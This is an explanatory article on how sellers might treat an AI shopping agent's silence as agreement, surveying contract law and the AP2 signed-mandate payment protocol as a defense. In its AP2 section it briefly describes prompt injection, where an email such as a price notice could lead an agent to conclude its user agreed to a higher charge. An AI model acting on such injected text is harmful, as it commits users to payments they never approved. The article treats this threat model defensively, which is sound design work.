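# Signed user mandates as a defense against silence-means-agreement clauses in purchases by AI agents

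## How a seller can treat an AI agent's silence as agreement

An AI shopping agent is software, built on a large language model (LLM), that finds, orders and pays for goods on a person's behalf. Buyers normally agree to a purchase by doing something, such as clicking, signing or saying yes, but some sellers write terms under which doing nothing commits the buyer. One defense against such terms is a signed mandate, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may do for its user. Some payment protocols for agents require a mandate before a purchase can complete. A seller without one can cite only the agent's silence as evidence of agreement. How much this helps the user depends on the payment system, contract law and each side's records.

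### Deemed assent

A deemed-assent clause is a term or message under which a party who stays silent, misses a deadline or carries on as before counts as having agreed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, calls the most common commercial kind a negative option. FTC (2021) uses the definition in the agency's telemarketing rule, which covers any provision under which the seller treats a customer's silence, or failure to refuse or cancel, as agreement. Examples include free trials that turn into paid plans and book clubs that announce the next book and then send it to every member who has not refused.

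Deemed assent is broader than the negative option because a seller or employer can apply it to any term, not only to a sale. In 2019, Thermo Fisher Scientific emailed its employees an arbitration agreement. According to *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), the agreement treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days as having accepted it. In October 2023, Tile, which makes tracking devices, told its account holders that using its apps on or after November 26 would mean agreeing to new terms. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, heard both disputes. It ruled for the employee in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026) and for Tile in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026).

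Automated contracting does not require treating silence as agreement. *A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (2024) describes a design in which software agents send one another offers, acceptances and rejections, and the session expires if an agent just waits. A seller who writes a clause that treats silence as assent chooses the opposite default for both sides.

### A coffee subscription at $10 and at $18

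Suppose a user pays $10 a month for a bag of coffee and has an agent manage the subscription. One Friday evening, the roaster writes to the agent that it will switch the user to an $18 plan unless the agent declines within 48 hours. The agent does not reply, so on Sunday evening the roaster changes the plan in its records. The new plan costs $8 more a month, or $96 a year, and the user may first learn of it from a card statement.

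Now suppose a company the user has never dealt with finds the agent's email address and writes that it has reserved an $18 coffee plan in her name, which will start in 48 hours unless the agent declines. This message reads almost like the roaster's, so a filter that looks only at wording will probably treat the two alike. But unlike the new company, which has only the agent's email address, the roaster has an existing contract that may say how prices change, a history of deliveries the user accepted, and quite possibly her card details.

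### Why software buyers are exposed

An agent can miss the deadline most simply by never opening the message. Many email agents act only when asked. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark for work in Microsoft Outlook, the agents' instructions describe what to do when the user makes a request. The test software also cuts off long tool results, so a price notice far down a long result may never reach the model.

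An agent that checks its mail on a schedule does better, but not much better if the checks are infrequent. If the coffee agent checks once a week and the notice arrives at a random moment, the chance that a check falls inside the 48 hours is 48/168, or about 29 percent. A seller who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero by writing just after a check. An agent that checks daily always looks in time, provided the notice has reached its inbox. One of the Tile plaintiffs found hers in a spam folder about three months later, and Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* gives defunct addresses and blocking by mail servers as other ways a notice can be missed.

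A notice can also reach the model without affecting what it does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) concerns LLM systems that lose side instructions when they condense their working text. In its inbox experiment, the listing tool returned up to 25 full emails at a time and marked them all as read. A coffee agent with a similar tool would log the $18 notice as read even if the model made no use of it. That log could hurt the user more than an unopened email would, since the employer in *Rickes* lost when the records showed only delivery.

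An agent may also see the default and leave it alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents and people on manipulative screens, including one with a pre-ticked box consenting to personalized advertising. To pass, the agent or person had to notice the box and untick it. The roaster's email likewise requires the agent to notice a default and reject it, but away from any page where the agent is already working.

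An agent may also miss a deadline because it misjudges the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that an LLM has no internal clock and can only infer the time from context. When agents in the study were told how long to work on a task, Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. Working for a full hour is a different skill from answering a letter by Sunday, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would miss the roaster's deadline, but they suggest that the rate will vary a good deal between models.

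A bargaining experiment is more like the coffee case. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Pairs running GPT-5.1 closed 12 deals out of 300 when they were told the time limit only at the start, and 97 when they were told the remaining time at every turn. The same model closed at least 98 percent of deals when the limit was a number of turns, so it could bargain. A 48-hour notice also states its limit only once. But newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, the agents in the experiment had no clock to consult, and a deadline of minutes, unlike one of two days, puts pressure on agents to keep each message short.

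An agent that is inactive between tasks also has to notice how much time has passed. If the coffee agent resumes on Monday and reads "within 48 hours" in a three-day-old email, it has to recognize that the deadline has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents know when time has made their information stale. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent, where guessing would score 50. The models tested are now old. A timer outside the model would solve much of this problem, but something must first recognize the clause and set the timer.

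A person watching would catch many of these mistakes, but users delegate so that they don't have to watch. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists subscription management among the tasks agents will take over and describes purchases an agent completes while the user is absent. The agent may also be unaware that a service has changed its terms. Kadaboina (2026) observes in *Anumati* that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two widely used protocols for linking agents to services and to one another, have no mechanism for notifying an agent of such changes.

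Very little published work deals with silence clauses aimed at AI agents, and there appears to be no court ruling, experiment or technical standard that addresses them directly. Kadaboina's preprint is the closest scholarly work. Kadaboina worries about agents that keep using a service under terms they have never evaluated, and proposes a consent record with an entry for every clause. That consent can lapse when a new version of the terms comes out, whereas a deemed-assent clause would extend it to the new version. A blog post by zarpa-cat, *When the agent is the subscriber*, is closer to the coffee example. It describes a provider that emails a new price and then counts the agent's next automated request as consent. zarpa-cat claims to be an AI agent and gives no actual instance, so the post is useful as a description of the problem but weak as evidence. The wider debate concerns agents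 that do act. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says “I Agree,” Who’s Consenting*, for instance, discusses whom the agent's click binds.

### Signatures, hashes and mandates

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character, such as turning $10 into $18, gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash, so the roaster and the user's wallet can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same order.

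A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number usually stored on a phone or other device, and gives out a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the file since. The check does not show that the signer understood what she signed, or even read it. Kadaboina built a system that recorded precisely which terms each customer of a consumer technology company had accepted, and the median customer spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen.

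A mandate applies both tools to an agent's authority. A closed mandate covers one finalized transaction and contains the hash of the merchant's signed order, so a mandate for the $10 plan does not match an order for the $18 plan. An open mandate sets limits in advance, for example at most $12 a month to this roaster, and the agent may sign closed mandates within those limits with its own key. Both kinds require a signature, which a missed deadline does not produce and the roaster cannot create without the user's key or her agent's.

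The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for agent purchases based on such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to an industry association that develops open standards, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* reports. The names of the mandates changed between versions, and older articles still use the old ones. FARIGATE, a vendor of mandate-checking software, attributes the names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate to version 0.1. As AP2 originally defined them, an Intent Mandate gave the agent authority in advance, a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of a specific cart, and a Payment Mandate alerted the card network and card issuer that an agent was involved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the purchase is authorized, and gives the Payment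 Mandate the larger role of showing the payment side that the payment is authorized. Each can be open or closed.

### Three questions to ask of any defense

Whether money can move depends on the payment system, whether anything is owed depends on contract law, and what each side can prove depends on the records. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers usually match in an ordinary shop, where the customer pays what she owes and gets a receipt.

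In the coffee example, the roaster may claim a debt even when AP2 blocks the payment. Suppose the roaster takes payment only through AP2. The user's wallet must receive a valid Payment Mandate before it releases any means of payment, and no mandate for $18 exists, so the roaster is not paid. It can still record the new price, ship the coffee and send invoices, arguing that the agent agreed by not answering. After three unpaid months, it claims $54. AP2's specification does not state that a blocked payment may leave a claimed debt; that is an inference. The specification lists what the parties must verify before a purchase goes through but does not cover how disputes are resolved, so a refusal to pay under AP2 cannot by itself settle whether the user owes the money.

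Small changes to the story change the answers one at a time.

| What happens | Can money move? | Is anything owed? | What can each side prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roaster takes only AP2 payments and the agent stays silent | No | The roaster says yes; contract law decides | The roaster can show its notice, the user her mandate for $10 |
| The roaster charges a stored card and the agent stays silent | Yes, unless the bank or card network stops it | The same dispute | The same records, plus the charge |
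| The agent declines in time by chat and keeps no copy | Yes, if the roaster charges a stored card anyway | No, if the refusal was valid | The user has no record of the refusal; the roaster has its notice |
| The stranger writes and the agent stays silent | No, since the stranger has no payment details | The stranger says yes, with no earlier contract to rely on | The stranger can show at most that it sent a message |

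With the stored card, the roaster already has the $18, so the user must notice the charge and seek a refund. This can easily happen even to a user whose agent supports AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard designed to work with AP2, but its *AP2 Mandates* makes the mandate rules active only where both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them. A roaster that has not declared support can keep charging the card as before.

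The chat refusal, by contrast, fails because the user has no record of it. The agent read the notice, understood it and answered in time, but the user could still lose the dispute.

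## Deciding whether silence would bind the buyer at law

Under contract law, a seller generally cannot make an offer and declare that the buyer's silence will count as acceptance. Most exceptions to this rule depend on earlier dealings between buyer and seller, so the roaster has a better chance of using them than the stranger does.

### Why silence is not normally acceptance

In early 1861, a London builder named Paul Felthouse tried to buy a horse from his nephew John. He thought they had settled on £30, while John thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. Felthouse offered to split the difference at £30 15s and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine." John never answered, but he meant to accept, and he told the auctioneer who was selling his farm stock that the horse was already sold. The auctioneer forgot and sold it for £33. Felthouse sued the auctioneer and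 had to show that the horse had become his before the auction.

The uncle lost in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), where Justice Willes of the Court of Common Pleas held that he had no right to make his nephew either write to refuse the sale or be bound by it. The nephew had decided to sell, but he had not told his uncle or done anything to bind himself. The case is weaker authority because the nephew was not a party. Justice Keating agreed with the result but thought that a dispute between uncle and nephew would probably have been harder to decide.

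The same rule appears in the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a treaty that mainly covers trade between businesses. Article 18(1) reads, "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade-law commission, collected court decisions on the article, including a 1998 Danish ruling that found no acceptance where the parties had never dealt with each other. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, uses the same sentence in Article 2.1.6 of its Principles. Neither text would normally govern a household's coffee order, but they show how widely legal systems share the rule.

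The reason, according to the commentary in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, is that the person making an offer chose to start the exchange, so the recipient is free to accept, refuse or ignore it. Without that freedom, a seller could create work and debts for anyone whose address it had. For example, a company that emailed a million shopping agents and got no reply from 1 percent of them would gain 10,000 customers.

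The words "in itself" allow silence to count as agreement when other factors give it that meaning. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, accepts this, but a sentence that the seller puts in its own offer is not such a factor.

### The exceptions in section 69

US courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which summarizes the common law but is not a statute. Its section 69, reprinted in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), treats silence as acceptance only in a short list of cases.

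Under one exception to the rule that silence is not acceptance, a person who takes the benefit of services accepts the offer if she had a reasonable chance to reject them and reason to know that the provider expected payment. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a carpenter who finds a collapsing porch and mends it while the owner watches. If the owner knows that the carpenter expects to be paid, the owner owes him for the work.

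Silence can also bind someone who intends it as acceptance, if the offeror gave her reason to understand that silence would be enough. Williston explains in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* why both conditions matter. People stay silent for many reasons, so without an invitation to accept by silence there can be no contract, whatever the person was thinking. Even with an invitation, her silence is ambiguous, and only her intention can settle what it meant. On this reasoning, a US court could have found for Paul Felthouse, because his letter invited acceptance by silence and his nephew intended to sell. The exception is of little use to the roaster, which would have to prove what the user was thinking about an email she had probably never seen.

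Earlier dealings matter more. Section 69 applies where, "because of previous dealings or otherwise", it is reasonable to expect someone who does not want the offer to say so. UNCITRAL's collection includes a 1992 New York federal decision in which the parties' course of dealing created a duty to object promptly, and the delay in objecting counted as acceptance. Earlier dealings can also bind a seller. UNIDROIT gives the example of a wine supplier that has regularly filled a customer's orders without confirming them. If the supplier ignores a large order for New Year, it is in breach, because the earlier dealings make its silence an acceptance.

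Finally, a person who treats offered goods as her own accepts the terms of the offer, unless those terms are manifestly unreasonable. Under this rule, opening an unrequested bag of coffee and drinking the coffee would count as acceptance, although consumer statutes now change that result.

Not all states use this list. Under Article 1942 of Louisiana's civil code, *Acceptance by silence* (Louisiana State Legislature, 1984), silence counts as acceptance if, because of special circumstances, it led the offeror to reasonably believe there was a contract. What the seller knew about the buyer's habits and limits is therefore important.

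The parties can also agree beforehand that silence will count as acceptance. UNIDROIT's commentary recognizes such agreements, and Butler and Mueller note in *Acceptance of an Offer* (2016) that parties may depart from the CISG's rules on acceptance. The roaster's best argument therefore probably comes from the terms of the original $10 subscription, which the user may have accepted years before she had an agent.

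### A stranger's offer with a deadline

The stranger who claims to have reserved an $18 plan has none of these arguments, because it has no earlier contract or course of dealing with the user and has delivered nothing. If no one accepts the offer within 48 hours, it lapses.

The agent does not need to answer, but a polite acknowledgment should do no harm. UNIDROIT's commentary does not treat an acknowledgment of receipt, or even an expression of interest, as acceptance. An automatic "thank you, we have received your message" is therefore safe, but "thank you, that works for us" might not be.

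### A change to an existing contract

Perales Viscasillas, in *Modification and Termination of the Contract (Art. 29 CISG)*, writes that for changes, as for new contracts, silence alone is not acceptance, though circumstances can make it so. UNCITRAL reports a 1996 Zurich judgment that reached this result when one party ignored a proposed change. If the coffee subscription has no clause about changes, the roaster's email is an offer to replace a $10 contract with an $18 one, and the user can ignore it.

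The harder case is a subscription whose standard terms let the roaster propose any change by email and treat silence as consent. The user agreed to those terms, so her lawyer would have to challenge the clause itself. Germany's highest civil court has examined a clause of this kind in detail.

Under one contract clause, Postbank, a branch of Deutsche Bank, told customers of changes at least two months ahead and treated anyone who did not decline by the starting date as having agreed. Each notice had to state that silence would count as agreement. A second clause applied the same procedure to fees for continuing services such as running an account, and customers who disliked a new fee could cancel free of charge. The federation of German consumer organizations challenged both clauses and lost in two courts in Cologne. The Bundesgerichtshof (2021) reversed those decisions on April 27, 2021,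 in case XI ZR 26/20, and held both clauses invalid in contracts with consumers.

The court began from the principle that changing a contract, like making one, requires an offer and an acceptance. Postbank's clause treated silence as acceptance. German law presumes that a standard term which departs this far from a basic legal principle is unfair to the customer, so the bank had to justify the clause, and the court found that it could not. A change took effect unless the customer acted to stop it, whether the customer was in favor, uninterested, ill or overwhelmed. In effect, the bank could unilaterally rewrite its contracts with less capable customers.

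Several German scholars had defended such clauses, arguing that courts could still review each new term for fairness. The court replied that this review generally does not reach the parties' main obligations, so it would not cover some of the most serious changes. The right to cancel also did not help a customer who wanted to keep her account on the old terms. The court accepted that a bank needs a simple way to manage many contracts, but found that a narrower clause could meet that need. For far-reaching changes, including open-ended increases in the price of the main service, a bank must obtain the customer's real agreement.

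The roaster's terms look worse than Postbank's because they give the user 48 hours to object instead of two months, and the new price is 80 percent higher. A German court would probably reject an equally open-ended clause in a coffee subscription, though this is an inference from a case about banks. PayTechLaw's *Fee and contract amendment clauses in bank GTCs invalid* points out that the ruling concerns only consumers, so a café with the same subscription could not rely on it directly. The ruling's reasoning also does not rule out clauses that allow minor, well-defined changes.

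The German court relied on a November 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-287/19. *Interpretations of PSD2 in C-287/19 DenizBank AG* (2020) describes how an Austrian consumer organization challenged several of DenizBank's standard terms, including one that used silence to change a customer's contract. EU payment law lets a payment provider and a customer agree that changes will take effect unless the customer objects in time. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted to limit this to non-essential changes.

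The court did not accept that limit. SCL's *The Strange Case of Contactless Payments Under PSD2* quotes its holding that the payment directive does not restrict which terms may change by tacit consent. But the court added that courts can still review the terms for unfairness when the customer is a consumer, as the German judges did. A clause can therefore be unfair even if a statute permits the silence procedure it uses.

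DenizBank also matters for the user's wallet, because a provider covered by EU payment law may notify the user of proposed changes to its terms and treat silence as agreement. The agent should therefore watch for such notices from the wallet provider, which checks the mandates, as well as from sellers.

### Automatic renewal

A renewal clause resembles deemed assent, but the buyer usually agreed to it at the start. If the user signed up for a year of coffee that renews unless she cancels, her silence at the end of the year leaves her earlier agreement in force, so the roaster needs no new acceptance.

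The result is different if the renewal term first appears in the offer to renew. UNIDROIT's example is a wine contract that expires on December 31. The buyer asks for renewal terms, and the supplier answers that it will assume agreement if it hears nothing by the end of November. The buyer dislikes the terms and does not reply. The contract expires without a new one replacing it, even though the buyer asked for the offer. An agent that receives a renewal notice therefore has to check the original contract, because it cannot tell from the notice alone whether silence will bind the buyer.

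EU law gives consumers some protection even when the renewal clause was in the original contract. The 1993 *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)* frees consumers from unfair terms and keeps the rest of the contract in force if it can stand without them. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including automatic extension of a fixed-term contract when the deadline for opting out is unreasonably early. A one-year coffee contract that the user could cancel only in its first month would probably fit that description. The list is only indicative, so a court still has to judge the particular clause. In the United States, subscription statutes add disclosure and cancellation duties for sellers.

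Renewal at a new price combines two of the six cases. The user may have agreed in advance to a second year without agreeing to pay $18 for it. Unless the renewal clause also lets the roaster set the price, the increase is a proposed change that the user must accept separately.

### Goods delivered and not rejected

A seller can make silence look more like acceptance by sending the goods, since the recipient will often open or use them, and under section 69 that use could bind her. In the United States, a federal statute, 39 U.S.C. 3009, removes this risk for most unordered goods sent by mail. The recipient may treat them as a gift, and the sender may not bill her. The statute exempts free samples marked as such and items that charities mail when asking for donations. Article 27 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive similarly frees consumers from paying for unsolicited goods, digital content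 and services, and adds that a consumer's failure to respond is not consent.

These laws help less against a roaster whose coffee she did order. Under section 2-606 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute behind most US sales law, a buyer accepts goods if she has had a reasonable chance to inspect them and does not reject them. But section 2-607 requires her to pay the contract rate, so keeping the usual bag does not raise her price from $10 to $18. The Zurich court similarly held in 1996 that a buyer who took delivery of more goods than the contract called for had accepted the larger quantity, but not the seller's proposed change in price.

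If the $18 plan comes with a larger bag, the user's position is weaker. The roaster can say it shipped the new product and she kept it, and she would have to answer that she never ordered it. An agent that compares deliveries with orders could catch the mismatch in time to reject the bag.

Goods on trial should be considered separately because the buyer asked for them. Williston notes in *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent* that someone who holds the offeror's property may have a duty to return it, which makes silence more likely to count as assent. A user who agreed to try the roaster's $90 grinder for 30 days may be bound to buy it if they stay silent when the trial ends.

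### An invoice or confirmation nobody disputes

An invoice normally records a debt that already exists, so ignoring one rarely creates a contract, but it can still weaken the buyer's case. Under section 282 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, keeping a statement of account for an unreasonably long time without objecting counts as agreement that the stated sum is correct. If the user ignores three monthly invoices for $18, the roaster can argue that she has admitted to owing $54. Her mandate for $10 would be good evidence against that, but a prompt objection would be better.

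German courts also give some effect to undisputed statements. In June 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) applied a savings bank's clause under which a customer acknowledges an account balance by not objecting within six weeks, even though the bank had taken a fee without legal basis. The customer did not lose his refund, however, because the court reasoned that his claim to the money arose only once the balance containing the fee counted as acknowledged.

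The time a customer has to challenge a price depends on the type of contract. German courts do not let energy customers contest a price increase if they failed to object within three years of the bill. Banks tried to use this rule to keep fees they had introduced by treating customers' silence as agreement. The consumer advice center Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg reports that the Bundesgerichtshof refused to apply the rule to bank fees in November 2024. Before that ruling, the center argued that state levies and taxes leave energy companies much less control over their prices than banks have over their fees.

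Silence is more likely to bind a business than a consumer. Suppose a café orders 100 bags of coffee at $10 each, and the roaster's written confirmation adds interest on late payments. Under UCC section 2-207, the added term is only a proposal if the buyer is a consumer. Between merchants, it becomes part of the contract unless the order expressly limited acceptance to its own terms, the addition materially alters the deal, or the café objects within a reasonable time. Under the official comment, ordinary interest on overdue invoices can become part of the contract this way. Raising the price to $18 would be a material alteration, so the café's silence should not make it part of the contract.

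German commercial custom goes further by requiring a merchant who receives another merchant's letter recording their oral deal to object promptly. Otherwise the letter determines the terms, even where it differs somewhat from the conversation. The rule does not apply if the sender acts dishonestly or departs so far from the deal that it could not expect agreement. The custom matters for an agent that negotiates by phone on a business's behalf, because the confirmation may be the only written record of the deal.

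Outside Germany, a sender cannot assume that the custom applies. UNCITRAL reports that in 1998 a Dresden court refused to apply it under the CISG because the sender had not proved an international usage that gives silence this meaning. In a 1995 Paris case, a confirmation that arrived after the parties had concluded their contract did not add the sender's standard terms to it. Trans-Lex, a collection of transnational commercial law principles, requires a reply where the parties have a long-standing relationship or where trade usage demands one.

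### Continued use of a service

The rule about silence does not fully protect a buyer who keeps using a service, because use is an action. If she knew of new terms and could easily have stopped, a court may treat her continued use as acceptance, as the Ninth Circuit did with Tile's customers. Software makes accidental acceptance more likely. A coffee agent that checks the roaster's ordering service every hour will use it 48 times before a 48-hour deadline expires, and each request could serve as evidence of acceptance.

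Section 69's conditions for services limit the argument. If a notice appears only in an email the agent never opened, the user has neither a reasonable chance to refuse the new terms nor reason to know of them, unless a court treats the agent's inbox as hers.

The argument has also failed in a German banking case. Bonheur and Kamprolf, in *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren*, describe a customer who sued his savings bank to recover fees that it had introduced through a deemed-assent clause. The bank contended that he had accepted the fees by continuing to use his account, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected this in the same November 2024 judgment. People can hardly manage without a bank account, so continuing to use one is weak evidence that they accept its new fees. Continued use of an optional service, such as a paid feed of coffee prices, might be stronger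 evidence.

### Whether an agent's inaction counts as the user's

The cases so far mostly involve people who could have read their own mail. A user who has an agent read her mail may never learn of an offer. A court would have to decide whether the agent's inaction counts as hers.

US law usually treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a computer program is not a legal agent, and its users are responsible for its malfunctions as they are for those of any other tool. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract by interacting, even if no person was aware of what the programs did. So a user cannot escape an order that her AI agent placed just by showing that she never saw it.

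Section 14 does not turn silence into acceptance, though. It concerns contracts that programs form by interacting, and leaves their terms to ordinary contract law. If the roaster's software sends a notice and the coffee agent does nothing, it is doubtful that the two programs have interacted. Section 15 of the same act is more dangerous for the user, because under it an electronic message can count as received once it enters a system she uses for such messages, even if no person knows it has arrived. The roaster might therefore prove that she received the notice in her agent's inbox, but it would still have to prove that she accepted.

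UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template with no legal force until a country enacts it, likewise covers the actions of automated systems. It attributes an action according to the procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. A court could perhaps read "action" to include a failure to act. Even then, the user would be treated as if she had ignored the email herself, and the ordinary rule would protect her.

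Attribution therefore matters mainly when one of the exceptions applies. Suppose the agent has declined the roaster's last five upgrade offers, each within an hour. The roaster could argue that, after this course of dealing, silence in response to a sixth offer signals consent. If the refusals count as the user's acts, she will have trouble denying responsibility for the pattern. An agent that sometimes answers such offers should answer all of them, or the user should tell sellers in advance that no reply means no.

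An agent's log could complicate the exception for intended silence. LLM agents often write out their reasoning, and a log might contain the sentence "The $18 plan is acceptable, so no reply is needed." The roaster would offer this as proof that the silence was deliberate. It appears to be an open question whether text from a program can count as the user's intention. A user could reply that she authorized the agent to manage deliveries, not to form intentions about price, but she would still have to explain the log.

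Users can also bind themselves by agreeing on how the software will work. UNIDROIT describes a car manufacturer and a parts supplier that set up a system to order components automatically when stocks fall. The orders bind both companies because both agreed to the system, even though no person takes part. A coffee subscriber would be closer to that example if the terms named the agent's inbox as the place for price notices and treated an unanswered notice as consent.

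The Ninth Circuit's 2026 rulings on Thermo Fisher and Tile concerned notices to people, so these conclusions about an agent's silence are inferred from older rules.

### What a mandate adds in each case

A mandate can change the evidence a court considers under these rules, though not the rules themselves. Louisiana's test is whether the seller reasonably believed that silence had formed a contract. A roaster that has seen a signed limit of $12 a month would struggle to claim that belief about an $18 plan. A closed mandate for $10 also records the last price the user demonstrably approved, which matters when the roaster relies on a delivery or an unpaid invoice. No court appears to have weighed a mandate in this way, so the last column of the table is inference.

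| Case | Does silence create a debt? | What a mandate adds |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's offer with a deadline | No, because the offeror cannot impose acceptance by silence | Very little, since the law already protects the buyer |
| A change to an existing contract | Possibly, if the original contract allows it; German law rejects open-ended clauses in banks' consumer terms | A great deal: proof of the old price, and no AP2 payment at the new one |
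| Automatic renewal | Usually, if the buyer agreed to renewal at the start; EU law may strike out an unreasonably early opt-out deadline | It can block an AP2 payment for the new term, but the debt may remain |
| Goods delivered and not rejected | Generally no for unordered goods sent to consumers; yes for ordered goods, at the contract price | Little for unordered goods; proof of product and price for ordered ones |
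| An invoice or confirmation not disputed | Sometimes, especially between businesses | Useful evidence against a wrong figure, but no substitute for objecting |
| Continued use of a service | Possibly, because use is an act | Some evidence of what the buyer approved, but it does not cancel the effect of the use |

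## Requiring a signature for each purchase

AP2 requires signatures for each purchase, and a silent agent never produces them. The roaster therefore can't get paid through AP2 just by treating silence as agreement, though it may have an argument in contract law for doing so. How well this requirement protects the user depends on which companies check the signatures and whether any of them could produce one without her.

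### Who does what in an AP2 purchase

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and the merchant payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, usually the user's wallet, holds her payment methods and releases them only for purchases she has authorized. The trusted surface is the screen or app that shows her what she is about to authorize and gets her consent. The card network and the bank that issued her card also take part, much as they do in other card payments.

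The AP2 specification assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an LLM follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email. It therefore treats every LLM in the system, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use an LLM, and any other party that has to check a mandate must do so with deterministic code. A price notice might lead the coffee agent to conclude that its user has agreed to pay $18, but it will have no effect on a program that compares two hashes.

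### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the user asks her agent for a $10 bag of coffee and keeps her phone at hand to approve the order. AP2 calls this mode "human present", and the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent assembles a cart at the roaster's store and asks to check out.
2. The roaster signs a record of the order, including the items and the total price. The specification's name for this signed checkout is `checkout_jwt`, after the JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. By signing, the roaster undertakes to fill the order.
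3. The agent picks one of the payment methods in the user's wallet and drafts two closed mandates, a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.
4. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which verifies it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card number that is good only for this purchase.
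6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the roaster. The roaster checks the mandate against the current order and passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and collects the payment. The user's bank may first ask her for further confirmation, as banks already do for some online purchases.
8. The processor returns a signed receipt for the payment, and the roaster returns one for the order.

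The hash of the roaster's signed order appears in both mandates, as `checkout_hash` in the Checkout Mandate and as `transaction_id` in the Payment Mandate. The Payment Mandate also includes the payee, the card and the amount in cents (1000 for a $10 bag). It does not list the goods, so it can show the wallet that the user is paying the roaster $10 without revealing which coffee she chose. Anyone who later needs to match the payment to the order can use the shared hash.

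A wallet could try to identify the order by hashing every coffee on the roaster's price list until one matched. To prevent this, the specification requires fresh randomness in each signed order, which normally comes from the signature itself. Two orders for the same bag at the same price therefore have different hashes, so a mandate for January's order does not match February's order for the same coffee.

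The hash shows that both mandates refer to one order, but not that the amounts agree. The agent drafts the Payment Mandate, and a faulty agent could attach an $18 payment to a $10 order. The wallet has access only to the payment, and the specification's list of merchant checks does not include comparing the order total with the authorized amount. The processor must confirm that the token is "appropriately scoped" to the order, which presumably covers the amount. A cautious designer would also have the trusted surface refuse to sign when the amounts differ, since it has both drafts before any money moves.

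### The 48-hour message again

The roaster could attach a signed order for $18 to its Friday email. That would prove what the roaster offered, but AP2 requires a separate signature to show that the user accepted. The agent never opens the email, so it drafts no mandates for the trusted surface to show, and the user signs nothing.

On Sunday evening, the roaster could try to charge $18 through AP2 with no mandate or by reusing the two mandates the user signed for her last $10 order. Every party that follows the specification would reject either attempt.

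| Party | What it needs | If the roaster has no mandate | If the roaster reuses the $10 mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaster | A Checkout Mandate whose hash matches its latest signed order | It may not complete the checkout | The hashes differ |
| Wallet | A valid Payment Mandate before it releases a payment token | It releases no token | The mandate authorizes $10 for an earlier order |
| Payment processor | A payment token that belongs to this order | It has no token to process | The token belongs to the earlier order |

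The roaster also gains nothing by changing the old mandate's amount from 1000 to 1800, because the user's signature would no longer match the altered text. It should not be able to collect another $10 by reusing the unaltered mandate either. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 v0.2, lists among the protocol's security requirements that each closed mandate authorize only one execution.

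The roaster's own check is the weakest of the three, because AP2 relies on the roaster to enforce a rule that restrains the roaster. The roaster can ignore the rule and ship the coffee, but the wallet and the processor have less reason to ignore it, and the roaster can't collect its $8 increase through AP2 without them. The Checkout Mandate is still useful as evidence, because a roaster that supports AP2 and claims an $18 sale should have a signed mandate for it and would have to explain a missing one.

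### Error codes and missing mandates

A party that receives a mandate must answer with a signed receipt, whether it accepts the mandate or rejects it. For rejections, the AP2 specification defines four error codes:

- `invalid_credential` means that the mandate failed verification, for example because someone altered the price after the user signed.
- `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate does not approve the requested action. A genuine $10 mandate for an $18 order would probably get this code.
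- `unresolved_constraint` means that the mandate contains a limit the verifier does not recognize, or that the verifier cannot confirm that the order stays within the limits.
- `mandates_not_supported` means that the verifier does not accept mandates for this action.

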